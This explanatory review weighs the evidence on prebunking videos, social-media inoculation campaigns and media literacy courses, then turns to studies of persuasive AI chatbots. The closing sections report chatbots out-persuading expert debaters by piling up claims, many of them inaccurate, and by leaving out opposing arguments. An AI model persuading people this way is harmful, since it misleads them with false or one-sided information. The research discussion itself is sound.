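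Later reminders might not need to be as frequent. Maertens and colleagues expect forgetting to slow down as people receive more boosters, and they told their reviewers it was "very likely" that more than five would protect someone for many months. This prediction comes from their theory, as nobody in the 2025 experiments received more than one planned booster.

Public-health programs already use this kind of repetition, at considerable expense. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (Krishna and Christakis, 2025) studied a program in rural Honduras that taught families about pregnancy and newborn care. Trained workers visited each household up to 22 times, usually for one to two hours. Krishna and Christakis suggest that friends could do some of the reminding for free by talking to each other. Among the 3,910 people the program targeted, those with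 more friends were more likely to know several of the facts at the final survey. But the researchers couldn't assign friends at random, and sociable people may differ in other ways. A fact about newborn care is also easier to pass on than the habit of noticing emotional language.

Persuasion also fades, including persuasion by AI systems, so a lesson doesn't have to last forever, but people need to have it in mind when the message or conversation arrives. In the housing study, people read the warning just before they talked to the chatbot. If they had read it two months earlier, they would have had to remember it without a reminder while discussing rents. A persuader who wants to win a vote can also wait until the week before it, when the effect needs to last only a few days.

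## What happened when prebunking ran on social media platforms?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to watch a whole video or finish a game. On a social media platform, a prebunking video runs as an advertisement, and people can skip it or scroll past. Researchers have tested whether the lessons still work under these conditions on YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, and during a European election. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded or helped run all of these campaigns.

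### Recognising a technique the next day

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos that each explain one manipulation technique. They ran two, about emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube ads for American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. YouTube showed the ads to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 of them watched for at least 30 seconds.

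Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or has no effect at all. A control group of similar users answered the same questions without seeing either video. Each group gave about 11,000 answers, and the viewers chose the right one of four options about 5 percentage points more often than the control group.

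This gain is slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The video about false dichotomies did better than the one about emotional language. It's still encouraging that viewers remembered anything, because half of them answered more than 18 hours after seeing the advertisement and they had taken no earlier test that could strengthen their memory.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Every headline contained a technique, so viewers who had just become more inclined to see manipulation everywhere would also have scored better. The viewers had also chosen not to skip the advertisement, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. Only about 4% of the viewers YouTube asked responded. People who watch an educational advertisement and then answer a question about it may be better at such questions anyway.

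In the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, van der Linden called the study a proof of concept that inoculation could reach hundreds of millions of people. The study showed that advertisements can deliver a lesson to a very large audience, but it did not measure what that audience watched, believed or shared afterwards.

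### Did people post anything different?

Researchers could test behaviour on Twitter, now called X, because it gave them access to users' public posts. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two campaigns there with the video about emotional language. The video was a good candidate because, in controlled experiments, it had repeatedly improved people's recognition of the technique and their stated intentions about what to share.

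The researchers started with 4,963 users who had posted at least one tweet that Birdwatch, Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking program, had classed as misinformation. They collected these users' recent followers and removed likely bots and very small accounts, which left 967,640 accounts. The paper describes these account holders as having shared misinformation, but the selection only required them to follow someone who had. Any who rarely shared misinformation themselves had little sharing to reduce.

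The pilot campaign in September 2021 used 100,000 accounts per group, and the full campaign a year later listed 323,993 per group. Ads aimed at the treatment group showed the inoculation video, while ads aimed at the control group showed a video about children's learning. The researchers predicted that the treatment group would post and retweet less angry or fearful language and fewer links to unreliable news sites. They used a language model to estimate the emotions in each tweet and scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to identify unreliable sites.

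None of these predictions came true. In the pilot, about 0.47% of tweets with links pointed to an unreliable site in both the treatment group (39,055 of 8.22 million) and the control group (39,361 of 8.37 million). In the full campaign, the researchers found no meaningful change in the emotions people expressed or retweeted. After the pilot, they also advertised a survey with the same kind of test as in the earlier experiments. Twitter showed the advertisements about 320,000 times, and the 68 valid replies showed no significant improvement in recognising manipulation.

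### How weak delivery hides an effect

The researchers mostly blame how the ads were delivered. They gave Twitter lists of usernames, but for privacy reasons the company used "fuzzy matching", so the ads targeted only about 30% of the listed users. About 25% of those saw a video. That means about 7.5% of the listed users saw one, and the researchers don't know which ones. They had to compare everyone on the treatment list with everyone on the control list, so they could measure only an intent-to-treat effect.

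If the video had improved some outcome by 5 points among the people who saw it, as it roughly did for recognition on YouTube, the overall effect would be 0.075 × 5, or 0.375 points, which is very hard to detect. If half of all people can answer a question correctly without a lesson, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, but about 280,000 per group for a 0.375-point gain.

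The same problem affects the links. If everyone who saw the video had halved the number of unreliable links they posted, the treatment group's rate would have fallen only from 0.47% to 0.45%. That difference is about 1,500 links, which a few very active users could cause by chance.

Exposure may have been lower still, because the paper describes fuzzy matching in two different ways. According to its methods section, Twitter targeted a random 30% of the listed users, but according to its discussion, 70% of the audience were unlisted people whom Twitter had matched to the list. If the discussion is right, only about 11,700 of the 39,067 treatment views in the full campaign came from listed accounts, which is under 4% of the treatment list. Some people in the control group may also have seen the inoculation video, which would further shrink the difference between the groups.

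The campaigns therefore provide little evidence either way about how the video affects people who watch it. Roozenbeek and colleagues doubt that the video itself was the problem, given its results in experiments. But they also give good reasons to expect little change even with perfect delivery. A video can stop someone from sharing a falsehood only if she would otherwise have shared it by mistake, rather than from habit or party loyalty. She must also pay attention to the video and then see the falsehood before she forgets the lesson. Each condition excludes more people, and the researchers conclude that large-scale changes in behaviour may be too much to expect from a short video.

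The Spot the Troll quiz, which teaches users to recognise fake accounts, did change behaviour on Twitter. People who took it retweeted less in the following week, but they cut back on content of every kind. The researchers suggest that the quiz made people less certain about what they could trust online.

### Opposite results from the same data

The Twitter team also ran analyses that it hadn't preregistered, partly to show how easily researchers can mistake noise for an effect. One method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If the share of angry retweets rose from 20% to 21% in the treatment group and from 20% to 23% in the control group, the estimated effect would be −2 percentage points.

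This calculation requires choosing how much time to include before and after the campaign began, and the answer depended heavily on that choice:

| Period analysed | Difference between the groups' retweets |
|---|---|
| All available data | Significant for most emotions |
| 24 or 12 hours on either side | Significant for some emotions, in inconsistent directions, but not for anger, fear or disgust |
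| 6 or 3 hours on either side | A different set of significant effects, some of them reversed |
| 1 hour on either side | Almost none |

The video is very unlikely to have caused the results for the whole period, since earlier research suggests that its effect fades within two days. Using another statistical method, the researchers found no effect on anger, fear or sadness over the whole study. When they cut the data off 72 hours after the start, they found with the same method that the treatment group expressed slightly more anger and sadness in its retweets. This contradicted both their prediction and the difference-in-differences results.

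Someone who had tried only one of these periods could have reported a statistically significant finding that prebunking works, or that it backfires. The researchers warn that earlier field studies also chose their periods arbitrarily, sometimes without preregistering them. They recommend deciding in advance how long an effect should last and keeping to that plan.

### Who answers a one-question poll?

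The reported effect of the Instagram campaign was much larger. In February 2025, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's example was a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, Instagram showed some users a new headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the treatment group, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% in the control group, a gap of 21 points.

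Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign people to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months. Users born in April, July or October formed the control group and didn't get the video. This is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but the researchers lost much of its benefit by polling only those members of the treatment group who had watched at least half the video (45,285 people, or 12% of those reached). The control group had no similar filter, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect the kind of person who watches half of an educational advertisement. In both groups, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the poll answered it, which left 403 answers in each.

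The control group's score is also odd, because guessing would produce about 50%. Most of the group chose "false dilemma", perhaps because the term was unfamiliar. Viewers may have chosen "fearmongering" because it matched the video they remembered. That would show some memory of the lesson, but a poll with only one headline and two answers can't show whether they could tell a manipulative headline from a neutral one.

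Five months later the researchers polled both groups again, probably reaching mostly different individuals, and found a 22-point gap. They suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easy to remember. But similar lessons faded within days or weeks in other experiments, so it's surprising that this one didn't fade at all. The gap could instead reflect a difference in the kinds of people who answered, which could easily last five months.

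Even if the video caused the entire 21-point gain, that gain applies only to people who watched at least half of it. If the video did nothing for everyone else, the average gain among all 375,597 people was about 2.6 points.

The researchers also counted clicks on a link to learn more about inoculation. The treatment group clicked it 0.31% of the times the poll appeared, and the control group 0.11%. This at least measures behaviour, but people who had watched half the video had already shown some interest in the subject.

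### The European election campaign

The largest campaign ran around the time of the European Parliament elections in June 2024. Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, worked with Google and Jigsaw to make three animated videos about scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents. The advertisements ran on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland, and were aimed mainly at people aged 45 and over.

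Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the videos reached more than 120 million people. Its audience figures for each video and country add up to about 124 million, so the total probably counts people once for each video they saw.

As in the American campaign, YouTube asked viewers to identify a technique, this time within 48 hours, and compared their answers with those of people who hadn't seen the video. The poll had 304,565 participants in four countries. The share of correct answers was an average of 1.53 percentage points higher among viewers. The video about discrediting had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the one about scapegoating had none in Poland.

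Moonshot multiplied each video's gain by its audience and reported that at least 1.5 million viewers had become better at recognising manipulation. If the viewers who took the poll were typical, this means that about 1.5 million more viewers could have answered one question correctly within two days. Nobody measured whether the campaign affected what people believed, shared or voted for.

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the same videos in 13 surveys with 19,735 people aged 45 and over. These surveys were controlled experiments that began three months after the election, so they measured what the videos can do when people watch them and didn't measure the campaign itself. Participants watched a prebunking video or highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi's career, then rated manipulative and neutral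 items and chose a technique, or "none of the above", for each. These are the effects of the 50-second versions, in standard deviations:

| Video | Gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral items | Naming the technique in manipulative items | Choosing "none of the above" for neutral items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Taking out of context | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.19 |
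| Discrediting | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.13 |

Viewers got better at naming a technique when one was present but worse at noticing when none was. The paper's "technique discernment" score combines these results misleadingly, by subtracting the percentage of neutral items labelled correctly from the percentage of manipulative items labelled correctly. A perfect judge would score 100 − 100, or 0, while someone who saw scapegoating in everything would score 100. Extra mistakes on neutral items therefore raise the score and contribute to the reported improvements of 0.20 to 0.38 for the longer videos.

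The ratings are a better guide than the labelling task, in which Biddlestone and colleagues suggest the unfamiliar wrong answers may have confused people. The videos made people rate manipulative items as slightly more manipulative and didn't change their ratings of neutral ones, so people got a little better at telling the two apart. The ratings support Moonshot's conclusion that the videos didn't make viewers distrust accurate information, but the labelling results don't.

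The effects on sharing were also small and mixed. All the videos made people more willing to share neutral items. The longer scapegoating video also made them slightly more willing to share manipulative ones, by 0.07 standard deviations.

Moonshot presents the surveys as confirming the live poll, with an average gain of 1.61% compared with 1.53%. But Moonshot first divided the survey results by six, a rule of thumb for converting effects in controlled experiments to effects in the field, so the close match depends on that choice.

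In the surveys, participants watched a prebunking video and then said whether they remembered seeing it, or another from the same campaign, in the past three months. Only about 3% did, although most participants lived in countries where the advertisements had run. People forget most advertisements, but a video can't help them much if they also forget what it taught.

### What the platforms let researchers measure

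None of the polls tested whether recognising a technique makes people less likely to be persuaded by it. Early tests of the Institute's seven devices had already cast doubt on that idea. A stronger test would show people a persuasive message some time after the advertisement and measure whether the message changed their attitudes.

The researchers reply that they can measure only what the platforms allow. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that YouTube doesn't publish data on what people watch, and that its advertising tools limited their study to one question per person. The Twitter paper adds that people share very little of what they see. A lesson could therefore help people ignore misleading posts without changing what they share, and researchers could test this with YouTube viewing times.

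This is a reasonable defence of the academics, but less so of Google, which owns YouTube and whose Jigsaw staff helped write the YouTube, Twitter and European studies. Privacy rules may restrict how Google can use viewing data, but it is much better placed than a university to check whether people who see these ads watch fewer misleading videos afterwards.

The advertisements were cheap to run. On YouTube, a view of at least 30 seconds cost about 5 cents. With a gain of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 views, or about $1, to produce one extra correct answer, measured within a day. The Instagram campaign cost $8.25 per thousand displays and showed its video about 889,000 times, for a total of roughly $7,300, or 2 cents per person reached and 16 cents per person who watched at least half. The two Twitter campaigns cost $15,563, about 11 cents per recorded view, including views of the control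 video. None of these figures includes the cost of making the videos.

Although the ads are cheap, campaigns have little control over their delivery. The Instagram team needed Meta's approval to advertise on social issues, and Meta's algorithm favoured users who were likely to respond. In September 2022, Roozenbeek wrote in *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* that society's chances would improve the more platforms worked with independent scientists. Elon Musk took over Twitter the following month, and the researchers then couldn't reach their contacts there for several months. In February 2023, the money left in their advertising account disappeared overnight, and they had to abandon a preregistered follow-up study.

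Google expanded its own campaigns quickly. It began in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, where Google says it reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks. Klepper (2023) reported in *Google’s now will be ‘prebunking’ online misinformation* that Germany would be next, and a campaign in Indonesia followed before the European elections. It's unclear whether Jigsaw still runs such campaigns, because the papers published in 2026 describe advertisements from 2024 and early 2025.

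## Do longer courses work better than short messages?

A school can teach the same pupils several times and let them practise between lessons, which is almost impossible with advertisements. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, suggests that the extra time helps. Media literacy teaching improved resilience to misinformation by 0.60 standard deviations on average, and programs with several sessions had larger effects than programs with one. *Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) also found that more sessions worked better across 51 programs, though its average effect was smaller, at 0.37.

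The 0.60 figure combines very different outcomes. Teaching reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced the sharing of misinformation by 1.04. Taken literally, the last figure means that the average person who had a lesson shares less misinformation than about 85% of people who didn't. That is hard to believe, because experiments usually measure sharing by asking people what they would share, and someone who has just had a lesson on misinformation can guess which answer the researchers want.

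The other two figures are also hard to reconcile. If a lesson lowers belief in false news by 0.27 and doesn't change belief in true news, discernment shouldn't improve by nearly three times as much. The two averages probably come from largely different sets of experiments.

### Why the averages may be too high

Published studies may overstate how well literacy teaching works. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that studies of such teaching may stay unpublished if they find no significant effect. Suppose a lesson's real effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people per group. In a study that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.4. If journals publish only the significant results, the average published effect will be at least twice the real one.

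Preregistration would make this less likely, but it was uncommon in this field. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 media literacy experiments published up to 2022. Researchers had preregistered only 27.5% of them, and more than half didn't report working out in advance how many participants they needed. About 81% took place online, where participants often answer the test questions in the same sitting as the lesson.

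The advantage of longer programs is also uncertain because nobody randomly assigned programs to have one session or several. Long courses mostly take place in schools and universities, while many short lessons reach adults through paid online surveys. The 2024 meta-analysis found that college students benefited more than adults recruited through those surveys, so the difference in audience may explain part of the apparent advantage of longer programs.

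Droog and colleagues found that most programs made people better at detecting misinformation, but that effects on attitudes and other persuasive outcomes were less consistent. Good scores on headline tests therefore don't guarantee resistance to persuasion.

### Tips and a one-hour lesson

In April 2017 Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News", which included advice to be sceptical of headlines, at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. Guess and colleagues tested the ten American tips shortly after the 2018 midterm elections, and a set of six during the 2019 Indian election (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, 2020). In India they ran one survey online, mostly with graduates, and another face to face in a largely rural area of Uttar Pradesh, where only 11% of participants used WhatsApp.

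Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tried something longer during the same Indian election. Participants received an hour of in-person training, which included two tools for verifying information. Badrinathan later joined three colleagues to test a much longer course in the state of Bihar, which Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Countering Misinformation Early*. These are the effects on discernment:

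| Program | Teaching time | People at the start | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | Minutes | 4,907 | +0.15 points on a 4-point scale | +0.05 points after about 3 weeks |
| Tips, India, online | Minutes | 3,273 | +0.06 points | No measurable effect |
| Tips, India, face to face | Minutes | 3,744 | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| One-hour training, India | 1 hour | 1,224 | No average effect | – |
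| Bihar course | 6 hours | 13,592 | +0.32 standard deviations | +0.26 standard deviations after about 4 months |

The American tips worked surprisingly well for a list that takes a few minutes to read. The share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%, while the share for mainstream headlines fell only from 57% to 55%. By the earlier formula, d′ rose from about 0.64 to 0.83, so readers became better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones as well as more suspicious. Among the online participants in India, d′ rose only from about 0.36 to 0.40. Two thirds of the American gain had disappeared three weeks later, and the tips had no measurable effect on which news sites people visited.

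Some participants hadn't absorbed the tips. When the researchers asked follow-up questions about them, 66% of the Americans answered correctly, but only 28% of the Indian online group did. In a course, a teacher can notice that students haven't understood and explain again.

### Six hours in Bihar

Bihar is India's poorest state, and 55% of pupils in the study's control group believed exorcism could cure snake bites. Amar and colleagues worked with a state government agency, Jeevika, which offered the course to pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The researchers chose about half the villages at random for four 90-minute sessions on misinformation, spread over 14 weeks. Pupils in the other villages had four sessions of conversational English, so both groups got a course, a teacher and a certificate.

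The first session explained what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered the pupils' own biases and those of the news media. In the third, pupils learned to check sources and images and to decide whether something was worth sharing. The last covered vaccines and how to correct a relative without starting an argument, which pupils practised by acting out a family dinner. They also had homework and took home a summary sheet after each session.

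A few weeks after the course, pupils rated eight health stories, including six that no teacher had discussed. Besides being more discerning, they relied less on dubious sources and less on alternative medicine for serious illness, by 0.21 standard deviations on each index. These are intent-to-treat effects, and pupils attended three of the four sessions on average.

However, the true health stories included claims that nearly everyone already believed, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infections. General suspicion could therefore be mistaken for better judgement, as in the 2019 survey of Bad News players. Belief in the true stories fell slightly at first.

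The follow-up survey is more convincing. About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and added political stories from India's 2024 election, a subject the teachers had avoided because of the partnership with the government. Pupils who had taken the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on discernment for these stories, and the two groups rated the true ones practically the same. The health facts that the pupils had learned can't easily explain this result. Neither can a general suspicion of news, unless the true stories were also very well known.

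The effect was still present after four months, much longer than the effects of most short lessons lasted. An earlier test after the course may have helped, since early testing strengthens the effects of games and videos. But the pupils gave only eight ratings in that test, which seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

These pupils' parents were also better at judging health stories, by 0.27 standard deviations, although they hadn't attended the course. Amar and colleagues suggest that parents learned from the handouts and from talking about the homework. That is plausible, but it's odd that they gained as much as the children who took the course. Only 11.5% of pupils owned a phone, so many may have answered on a parent's phone, and one could have overheard or prompted the other. The benefit to parents needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

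The course changed pupils' behaviour less than their beliefs. The researchers offered pupils a lottery for a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" to help dispel rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course had no significant effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation but girls didn't, which the researchers attribute to the limits on what girls in Bihar can do in public.

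The six-hour course worked where the one-hour training had failed, but length may not be the reason. The two also differed in setting, teaching and subject, and Amar and colleagues never varied the length of their own course. Pupils seemed to need at least two sessions before there was any effect, but keener pupils attend more sessions, so this comparison is biased. Some of the effect could also come from better teaching, because the misinformation course had 50 teachers picked from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, while a different consultant hired the English teachers.

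### Learning to leave the page

A 30-second video can name a technique and show an example, but it is too short to build a habit. The habit with the best classroom evidence is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about whoever is behind it. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute. Its website has a .org address and describes a non-profit organisation that works to improve health, but a few seconds of searching shows that large food companies fund it.

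Someone could study that website for an hour, looking for loaded language or false choices, and never learn this. Knowing the subject helps, but nobody knows every subject, and lateral reading lets people use what others know. In Education Week (2023), a researcher who studies lateral reading noted that even award-winning academics fall for misleading sites outside their own field.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested six lessons of about an hour each in an American school district. Of about 500 pupils in a compulsory government course, half took these lessons and half had the usual ones. The pupils who learned lateral reading doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points.

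The researchers' own summary describes this study as a matched comparison, in which the two groups of classes were similar but weren't assigned the lessons at random, although Andrews calls it a randomised experiment. A larger Canadian project had the same limitation. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues taught 2,278 pupils, of whom 316 were in classes that could be compared with another class under a matched teacher. There is good evidence that pupils can learn lateral reading, but it is much less clear whether they still do it at home a year later, when nobody is marking them.

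In *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), the librarian Goodsett accepts that the method works but doubts that students will use it, because it depends on each of them finding the willpower to stop and check despite habit, algorithms and loyalty to favourite creators. She would rather help students choose better sources in advance, so that they have less to check.

Longer courses also leave time for practice with feedback. In earlier experiments, adding this to the Bad News game worked better than the game alone. In Bihar, pupils rehearsed a difficult conversation and got to try again. They judged new stories better than the control group did, even though they scored no better on questions about the biases they had studied. Critics of the interwar lessons feared roughly the opposite, that pupils who could recite the seven propaganda devices would be no better at judging new material.

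None of these trials included a persuasive chatbot. A pupil who reads laterally could check a chatbot's figures on zoning, but if the figures are right and the chatbot has left out the other side, she would have to think to search for arguments it never mentioned. A trial of an AI course would need to test whether pupils do that, and whether their attitudes shift less when a chatbot argues with them. Asking pupils how well they understand AI wouldn't answer either question.

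### Does teaching suspicion damage trust?

People normally assume that others are telling the truth, and they are usually right. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes earlier experiments in which researchers made participants suspicious of a message's sender. The participants became better at detecting false messages but worse at recognising true ones. A literacy course could have the same effect on a whole class. Pfänder and Altay add that most people can already spot false news when asked, so motivating them to do it may be more useful than teaching the skill again.

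*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* tested this worry with cancer news. Tips like Facebook's made American adults more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate articles. This could do serious harm if it leads a patient to dismiss sound treatment advice.

The balance looks better for political news. Guess and colleagues combined their results with records of the websites that some American participants had visited. They estimated that people would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they encountered if they had read the tips, compared with 62.9% if they had not. This outcome was calculated rather than observed, but the calculation addresses the problem that headline tests contain far more false news than people see in real life. The tips did little harm because they mainly lowered belief in obscure and partisan outlets, and Americans get most of their news from well-known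 ones.

*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* tested a Hungarian program that encouraged participants to see themselves as the family's expert on misinformation. Four weeks later, they believed less fake political news than the control group did and rated real news the same. The improvement in discernment was small, at 0.21 standard deviations. It was statistically significant in a conventional test, but a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no effect by about four to one.

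Amar and colleagues go further and defend a little extra suspicion. Their pupils started out trusting nearly everything, and prominent Indian news channels had broadcast video game clips as combat footage during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Doubting the news more is often correct there. The same lesson could do harm in a country with reliable newspapers and a cynical public. In a 2024 survey that Goodsett cites, 69% of American teenagers said news organisations deliberately bias their content. Nothing suggests media literacy courses caused this, but a course that only taught those teenagers to look for manipulation would reinforce the suspicion they already had.

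### Teachers, money and people who have left school

The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per pupil. Amar and colleagues estimate that it could cost less than $1 if ordinary teachers gave the lessons and the start-up costs were left out, but nobody has shown that this cheaper version works. Amar's team chose not to use ordinary teachers because Bihar's are overworked and often absent. They also used new libraries, sent staff to remind families about classes, and made surprise visits to check that teachers had turned up.

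Even $4.84 per pupil is a lot compared with current spending. UNESCO ran 26 media literacy programs in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 on a total budget of just under $5 million, according to *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Stainfield and Weaver, 2024). That budget would pay for the Bihar course for about a million pupils, while Bihar alone has 127 million people.

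School courses also miss most of the population. In Bihar, 42% of pupils drop out before the tenth grade, and most voters everywhere left school long ago. Schoenberger, reporting on the study, says that these adults are hard to reach and that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach children to recognise it. One Indian member of parliament held a public event to promote cow urine as a cure for Covid-19, a claim that the Bihar course taught pupils to doubt.

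Some governments have introduced long courses anyway. Finland has long included media literacy in its school curriculum, and New Jersey was the first American state to require it from kindergarten onwards. Amar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no rigorous study had measured the effects of sustained courses, apart from a small and flawed trial in Nigeria. Comparing Finland with other countries can't isolate the effect of its courses, because Finns may also differ in education, trust and the quality of their newspapers. Once every school in a country teaches media literacy, no untaught group remains for comparison. A government still introducing a curriculum could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which districts start first. Badrinathan's next project, in Brazilian public schools, will instead compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

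## How does AI persuasion differ from the propaganda these programs were built for?

When Father Coughlin spoke on the radio, millions of people heard the same words, so the Institute for Propaganda Analysis could print his speeches, mark the propaganda devices in them and send the marked copies to schools. Conversations with a chatbot leave no common text to mark up, because each person's replies change what comes next. Even the people who write the chatbot's instructions can't predict exactly what it will write. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) contrasts this with prebunking games, where a fixed decision tree limits the possible responses.

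A chatbot can also adapt its arguments to the defences people have learned. Suppose the woman discussing housing was once taught a refutation of a common argument for denser building. A leaflet would just repeat the argument, but if she gives her refutation to a chatbot, it can look for a weakness or concede the point and offer three other arguments.

Conversations persuade people more than fixed messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. But the conversations averaged seven turns and were probably much longer than 200 words, so some of the gain could come from the extra material rather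 than from answering objections.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade others in competitions or for a living. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, exchanged messages with a human or a chatbot, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a bot about a non-political topic.

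The human persuaders were highly experienced. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

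| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. (The last row compares them only with the chatbots in their own experiment. Measured that way, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching.)

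The researchers had more success when they made the chatbots match the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds on each, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the chatbots write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

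To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and kept the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions also slowed the humans down, and speed and length mattered a great deal. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. So might a friend or a family doctor, since all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers. We also can't tell from these experiments how chatbots would compare with people who speak face to face.

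### Why quantity persuades

The researchers attribute the chatbots' advantage to the amount of information they supply, measured by the number of checkable claims they make. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the chatbots also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by only about 7 points.

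The 2025 experiments support this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two methods from psychology did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Giving the models information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, so fears about personally tailored propaganda look exaggerated, at least for these methods.

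The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The slowed chatbots made about 12 claims and persuaded people no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or other things matter too, such as how much time the reader has to think of objections. Slowing the chatbots changed their speed, length and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

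"Information" in these studies includes false information. The 2025 team checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. This is a difference between about seven inaccurate claims per conversation and about one.

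The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't fixed. One training method made models more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. In the 2026 experiments, some chatbots were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

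### Facts without devices

A chatbot could make 37 specific claims about zoning, rents and building costs without calling anyone names, invoking patriotic symbols or saying that everybody else has changed their mind. Of the Institute's seven devices, only card stacking, which the Institute considered the hardest to detect, would clearly apply, because the chatbot leaves out the other side and may get some facts wrong. It could also persuade without the fear, scapegoating or false choices that modern games and videos teach people to spot. This is an inference from how the chatbots persuade, and researchers could test it by counting the devices in the transcripts.

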